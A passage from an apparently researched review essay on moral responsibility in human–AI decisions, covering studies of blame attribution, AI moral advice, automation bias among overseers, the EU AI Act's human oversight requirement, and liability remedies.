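That pattern does not hold for the hospital. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 when a doctor had acted alone, 5.10 when a doctor had worked with an AI system and 5.80 when the AI system had acted alone. This fits the higher rating for management in the German survey. In a second study, participants rated the hospital no more responsible when a doctor had worked interactively with the AI system than when a doctor had acted alone.

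Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to contradict Longin and colleagues directly. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against applicants. An investigation blamed the team but did not identify which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100. The human's share was between 7 and 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. This held even when participants imagined themselves as the human. In the fourth study, the share they assigned themselves was 45.30 with a human teammate and 55.64 with an AI system.

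Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that an AI system has less autonomy, meaning less freedom to act otherwise. In the study that tested this, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.33 of the 12.15 points, so more than half of the effect needs another explanation. The degree to which participants thought the teammate had a mind made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the German finding about consciousness.

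The slider probably explains much of the disagreement, because it forces participants to give the human whatever responsibility they withhold from the machine. The German ratings can be converted to the same format by calculating the doctor's share of the doctor's and recommender's combined points. That share is 59 percent with a colleague (5.02 of 8.51 points) and 75 percent with an AI system (5.22 of 7.00). On a slider, this would look like a shift of almost 16 percentage points towards the human, although the doctor's own rating rose by only 0.20. Most of the shift comes from respondents blaming the machine less than they would blame a colleague. The slider also left out developers and managers, who were assigned much of the responsibility in the German survey.

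Blame also depends on whether people know who made the mistake. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied humans and machines that acted independently of each other in driving, medicine and the military. In three studies with 628 participants, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. Participants in the bank studies were not told who had made the mistake, so they had to rely on assumptions about who is usually in charge.

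But *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a study in which almost 5,000 people blamed the driver more than the car even when they knew both had made mistakes. The driver and the car shared a single task, and people may expect the human to be in charge of it. The same expectation could explain why the doctor's rating in the German survey stayed so high.

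### Advice as relief

All these studies measure onlookers' judgments. A doctor who receives advice might also feel less burdened by the decision, whatever patients think. Uhl's group studied a related question in an experiment on moral advice.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people in the United States whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley, killing the stranger but saving five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some were told that it came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a "moral advisor". In half of the conditions, the researchers deleted the reasons and kept only the recommendation. The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

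| Source named | Reasons included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, but adding reasons to it had no detectable further effect. The researchers infer that people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma and justify following it afterwards. As evidence, they note that participants who followed the advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral advisor's (2.79 against 3.19 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included reasons), yet found the same text more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79).

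The experiment did not measure relief, however, or how responsible participants felt. Participants may instead have followed the advice because they had no firm view or thought the researchers expected it. Deleting the other sentences also may not have removed much of the argument, because a recommendation to sacrifice one person to save five already contains the main reason for doing it.

*Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with German trainee general practitioners, provides more direct evidence of relief. The trainees agreed that a doctor cannot pass medical responsibility to a language model, but they described its support as a relief that could make decisions feel easier. Some worried that this support might weaken their sense of responsibility. If it does, doctors could become less careful while their patients blame them as much as before.

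## Whether a human overseer keeps responsibility in human hands

The usual remedy for worries about delegation and machine advice is to let a person make the final decision, or at least approve it. That person can stop the machine before it does harm and answer for the outcome afterwards. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

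Preventing harm and answering for it are separate aims. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that effective overseers need enough causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility. An overseer with bad intentions can therefore be fully responsible for a machine's decision but ineffective as a safeguard.

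### Does the overseer correct the machine?

In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied overseers who stood to gain from a machine's bad decision. In their online experiments, Player B claims part of 10 units, and an algorithm also names an amount for B. B gets the smaller of the two amounts, and Player A gets the rest. If B asks for 7 and the algorithm for 4, B gets 4 and A gets 6. B and the algorithm can each lower the amount the other asked for, but neither can raise it.

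In one arrangement, the machine corrects the human: B names an amount without knowing the algorithm's, which may be lower. Players asked for about as much as when another person took the algorithm's place. In the other arrangement, B sees the algorithm's amount first and can correct it by asking for less. Players who saw that the algorithm would not limit them asked for more. The researchers conclude that people "take advantage of rather than correct bad decisions by machines". Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea" in *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, the slides for a talk.

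Whether oversight failed here depends on what it is compared with. Since the smaller amount counts, B could never leave A worse off than the algorithm alone would have. But A could end up worse off than if B had decided without the algorithm, for example if B would have taken 5 units alone but took 8 after seeing that the algorithm's amount was 8.

The two arrangements also differ in that B sees the algorithm's amount only in the second. No version on the slides has B review another *person's* demand after seeing it, so a greedy human colleague might have had the same effect. B also profits when the algorithm demands a large amount, as a landlord might profit from rent-setting software, whereas a doctor gains nothing from a missed tumour.

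This game has no responsibility gap, because Player B knew the amount the algorithm had requested, could have lowered it, and kept the money. Oversight kept a human responsible but did not protect Player A.

Overseers with nothing to gain may fail because they trust the machine too much. In *Zombies in the Loop*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) analysed the answers of 1,593 Americans in three experiments. In one scenario, participants imagined being recruiters choosing between a friend and a better-qualified stranger. An adviser told them that hiring the friend was or was not ethically acceptable, and they rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they would hire the stranger.

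In the first experiment, the adviser was either an impartial person or an algorithm modelled on impartial people. Approval of the friend lowered the rating by 16 points when it came from the person and by 13 when it came from the algorithm, which is not a significant difference. In the second experiment, participants learned that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice would be based on, but they followed it anyway. In the third, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm modelled on convicted criminals. Participants disregarded the criminal, but the algorithm still influenced them.

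The experiments made it easy to follow advice thoughtlessly. Participants received a flat $1.25 and read that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice. A recruiter who has to explain a hiring decision to a manager might examine the source of the advice more carefully. The dilemmas also had no agreed right answer, so the experiments show that people let dubious algorithms influence them, but not that people miss clear errors.

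*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit that they did not know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. This matters for oversight because an overseer in doubt should often withhold approval. But the researchers designed the questions so that the AI was almost always wrong, and the effect may differ with a system that is usually right.

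Professionals might do better. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, including Uhl, tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than ten years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from a real AI model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. For cases where an expert's first estimate and final answer were both wrong, the researchers calculated how much weight the first estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final answer.

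| AI's estimate | Weight of own estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 percentage points of the expert's | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Further away | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Rosbach and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The experts relied most on the AI when it repeated their own mistake. The two rows are not fully comparable, because the researchers limited the first row to cases where expert and AI had erred in the same direction but did not filter the second row this way. It is also reasonable to give some extra weight to a second opinion that agrees with one's own, but only if the two readers tend to make different mistakes.

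Half of the estimates were made against a ten-second timer, and the image blurred once most of the time had run out. Under this pressure, the experts relied on the AI more overall, and it mattered less whether the AI agreed with them. The researchers had expected the pressure to strengthen the bias. The result is still a concern for busy hospitals, because a doctor who accepts the AI's estimates more readily will catch fewer of its errors.

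The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. But awareness may not be enough, since people followed an algorithm even after learning that it imitated criminals. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, defends oversight as a necessary safeguard but argues that the Act relies on questionable assumptions about human judgment.

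### Can the overseer fairly be held responsible?

*An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues, including Uhl, 2025) argues that a diagnostic system weakens both of the usual conditions for moral responsibility, even though the doctor still makes the decision. The paper is responding to the objection that all the responsibility seems to lie with the doctor, because the system supplies only one piece of information, unlike the machines in Andreas Matthias's argument, which act on their own.

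The first is the epistemic condition. When two doctors disagree about a scan, each can ask for the other's reasons and weigh them. An opaque system gives the doctor a result without reasons, so the doctor has difficulty spotting a faulty result. The doctor also owes the patient an explanation, and cannot properly explain a diagnosis that rests partly on a result nobody can interpret. Software can highlight the parts of an image that influenced the result, but Ammeling and colleagues doubt that this can replace a discussion between doctors.

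Current language models weaken this argument because they can discuss a scan at length, although the reasons they give may not be what produced their answer. The same article also includes the counterargument that doctors could treat a well-tested AI system like paracetamol, which they have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, or like laboratory tests, which they rely on because they know the error rates. Known error rates justify using the system in general, but a doctor can't use them to tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient, which an overseer is supposed to notice.

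The control condition is about the system's history. A bias in the training data can lead to a wrong diagnosis years later, and a doctor who used an approved system with due care did not choose those data. Developers, suppliers and regulators also influenced the result, and each can blame the others. Ammeling and colleagues conclude that having the final say does not make the doctor responsible for everything that led up to the decision, though they do not conclude that the doctor is blameless.

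### Does the overseer feel responsible?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into ten critical situations. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving only four, two or one available. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

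Those with a single option felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI's own responsibility, which did not change according to the abstract but differed significantly between one and six options according to the results.)

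Participants with a single option rated their responsibility lower, which is hardly a bias because they had almost no control. The other groups' ratings are more troubling, because people who had a choice felt more responsible than people who had none, even though no available action could have prevented the last crash. Unless those with a choice were thinking of the earlier rounds, they were responding to the appearance of control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", which make overseers feel responsible without letting them change the outcome. The option to reject every action may have been such a choice, and participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

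In this task, limiting the options also improved participants' decisions, and therefore safety, only when a single option remained and they had nothing left to decide.

### Blaming the overseer for too much

In his incentive argument, Uhl warns that people may blame humans too little when a machine is involved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure and so protects the technology and its makers. Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

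The German survey on medical diagnosis fits Elish's warning at least as well as Uhl's, because respondents held the doctor highly responsible even when the bad advice came from a machine. They did not, however, put all the blame on the doctor. The drone experiment also suggests that overseers may accept blame they do not deserve, which would make them convenient scapegoats.

Both dangers can occur together. A company could put a human in the loop to have someone to blame, and that person could approve whatever the machine proposes.

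### Remedies

Krügel and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that the human decides and the machine corrects. In their game this could not hurt Player A, because players did not ask for more and the machine could only lower the amount. The benefit depended on how low someone had set the algorithm's amount.

Few real decisions have such an obvious safe direction. Software that can overrule a diagnosis may replace a right one with a wrong one, and it takes the final decision away from the doctor. In a milder version, the doctor would record a diagnosis and the system could then flag a disagreement. That keeps the doctor in control, but the pathology experiment suggests that the system will miss mistakes it shares with the doctor, and that doctors may give its advice less weight when it does flag a disagreement.

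Feier and colleagues propose making companies liable for their systems. Such liability does not depend on the overseer's attention or conscience, which suits order ethics, and it also affects the developers and managers whose earlier choices the doctor could not control. The German survey suggests the public might accept it, though respondents rated moral responsibility, not who should pay.

The law can make a company pay even for harm it could not have foreseen, so liability can compensate victims where Andreas Matthias sees a responsibility gap. But it does not make anyone blameworthy, so people who want someone punished may remain dissatisfied. Companies might also hire a human to approve each decision and then blame that person, so the rules would have to stop them from using the approval as a defence. None of the experiments on oversight varied who was liable, so they cannot show how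 much more careful liability would make companies.

Ammeling and colleagues recommend assigning duties before anything goes wrong. For instance, a developer might have to document which patients the training data cover, and a hospital might have to monitor the system's error rate. After a wrong diagnosis, investigators could ask who had neglected a duty, which is easier to establish than whether anyone could have foreseen the specific error. Harm can still occur when everyone has done their duty, and liability without fault seems better suited to those cases.

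The duties would need to cover more than approving results. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. These agents take many steps toward a goal on their own, and they work so fast and across so many systems that a small mistake can spread widely. Passi and Singh therefore discuss monitoring and steering agents while they work and auditing them afterwards. They make separate recommendations for the companies that build agents and those that deploy them.

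Ammeling and colleagues also favour "meaningful human control", by which they mean identifying everyone involved in a diagnosis and examining their roles, duties and moral reasons. Such an investigation might find a manager who bought an untested system, whereas under the simple rule that the doctor decides, the search would have stopped at the doctor. But the method cannot create control where nobody had any, and because a long list of contributors can itself diffuse responsibility, it works best when each person already has a definite duty.

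Some philosophers, including Maximilian Kiener and, in a joint paper, Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, want people to voluntarily take responsibility for such harm. Krügel and colleagues have two doubts about this. The first is that nobody can count on people to do it, since it goes beyond what duty requires, as Lang and his co-authors admit. The second is that the people harmed may not accept it.

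The first doubt is more serious in order ethics, because the proposal would have people take on a burden that others can avoid. The second may matter less when a doctor steps forward, since the public already holds doctors highly responsible. People might find it harder to accept an apology from a software company, especially if the company offered it in place of compensation.

Uhl now works mainly on the design of the systems. In Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Studie Vertrauen & KI* (2026), a press release from his university, he says that experts are often too sceptical of AI and laypeople too trusting, and that responsibility must remain with the human. His claim about experts seems to conflict with the pathology experiment, but even in that experiment the experts gave the AI less weight when it disagreed with them, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

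Uhl's team is testing systems that show experts which parts of an image determined a diagnosis, or how certain the system is of it. According to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Vertrauen durch Transparenz* (2025), the project's original plan also included ways for users to correct faulty results and explanations. The team currently tests its ideas by having participants sort pictures of cats into domestic cats, wildcats and big cats. It hopes to present prototypes by the end of 2027. The press release describes explanations and certainty ratings as ways of increasing trust. More trust helps only when the machine is right, so the better test is whether these features also help people reject its errors.

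The team has tried chatbots for laypeople that ask questions instead of giving moral advice. American Republicans and Democrats talked to either an ordinary chatbot or a questioning one and then redistributed tax money. Those who had talked to the questioning chatbot favoured their own party less. We can't tell from this comparison whether the questions reduced favouritism or the ordinary chatbot increased it.

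### The case for deferring to the machine

In *Humans Out of the Loop*, the abstract of a talk, Johannes Himmelreich (2026) rejects the assumption that a human should always be able to intervene. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore ignore AI advice when they need it most. He concludes that, in some situations, decision-makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. If they refuse, others may make the commitment for them.

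There is evidence that adding a human can make decisions worse. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, especially in decision-making tasks. Krügel and colleagues also accept that AI may one day become so much better than doctors that working with them would only lower its performance.

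However, the average does not show whether the human or the AI was better at a given task, so it supports deferring to the AI only where someone has shown that the AI is better. Deferring would have been a poor idea in the pathology experiment, where the AI was highly accurate on only half of the images. The people in the *Zombies* experiments already deferred too readily. Committing in advance to rely on the AI does at least make clear who is responsible, because whoever makes the commitment can examine the system's record without time pressure and answer for the decision. This is close to Ezio Di Nucci's view of delegation.

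*Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when a person's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision, even if an AI would decide correctly. This argument also counts against oversight in which the human merely approves the machine's decision, because a judge who has promised to accept whatever sentence the machine proposes hardly owns that decision.
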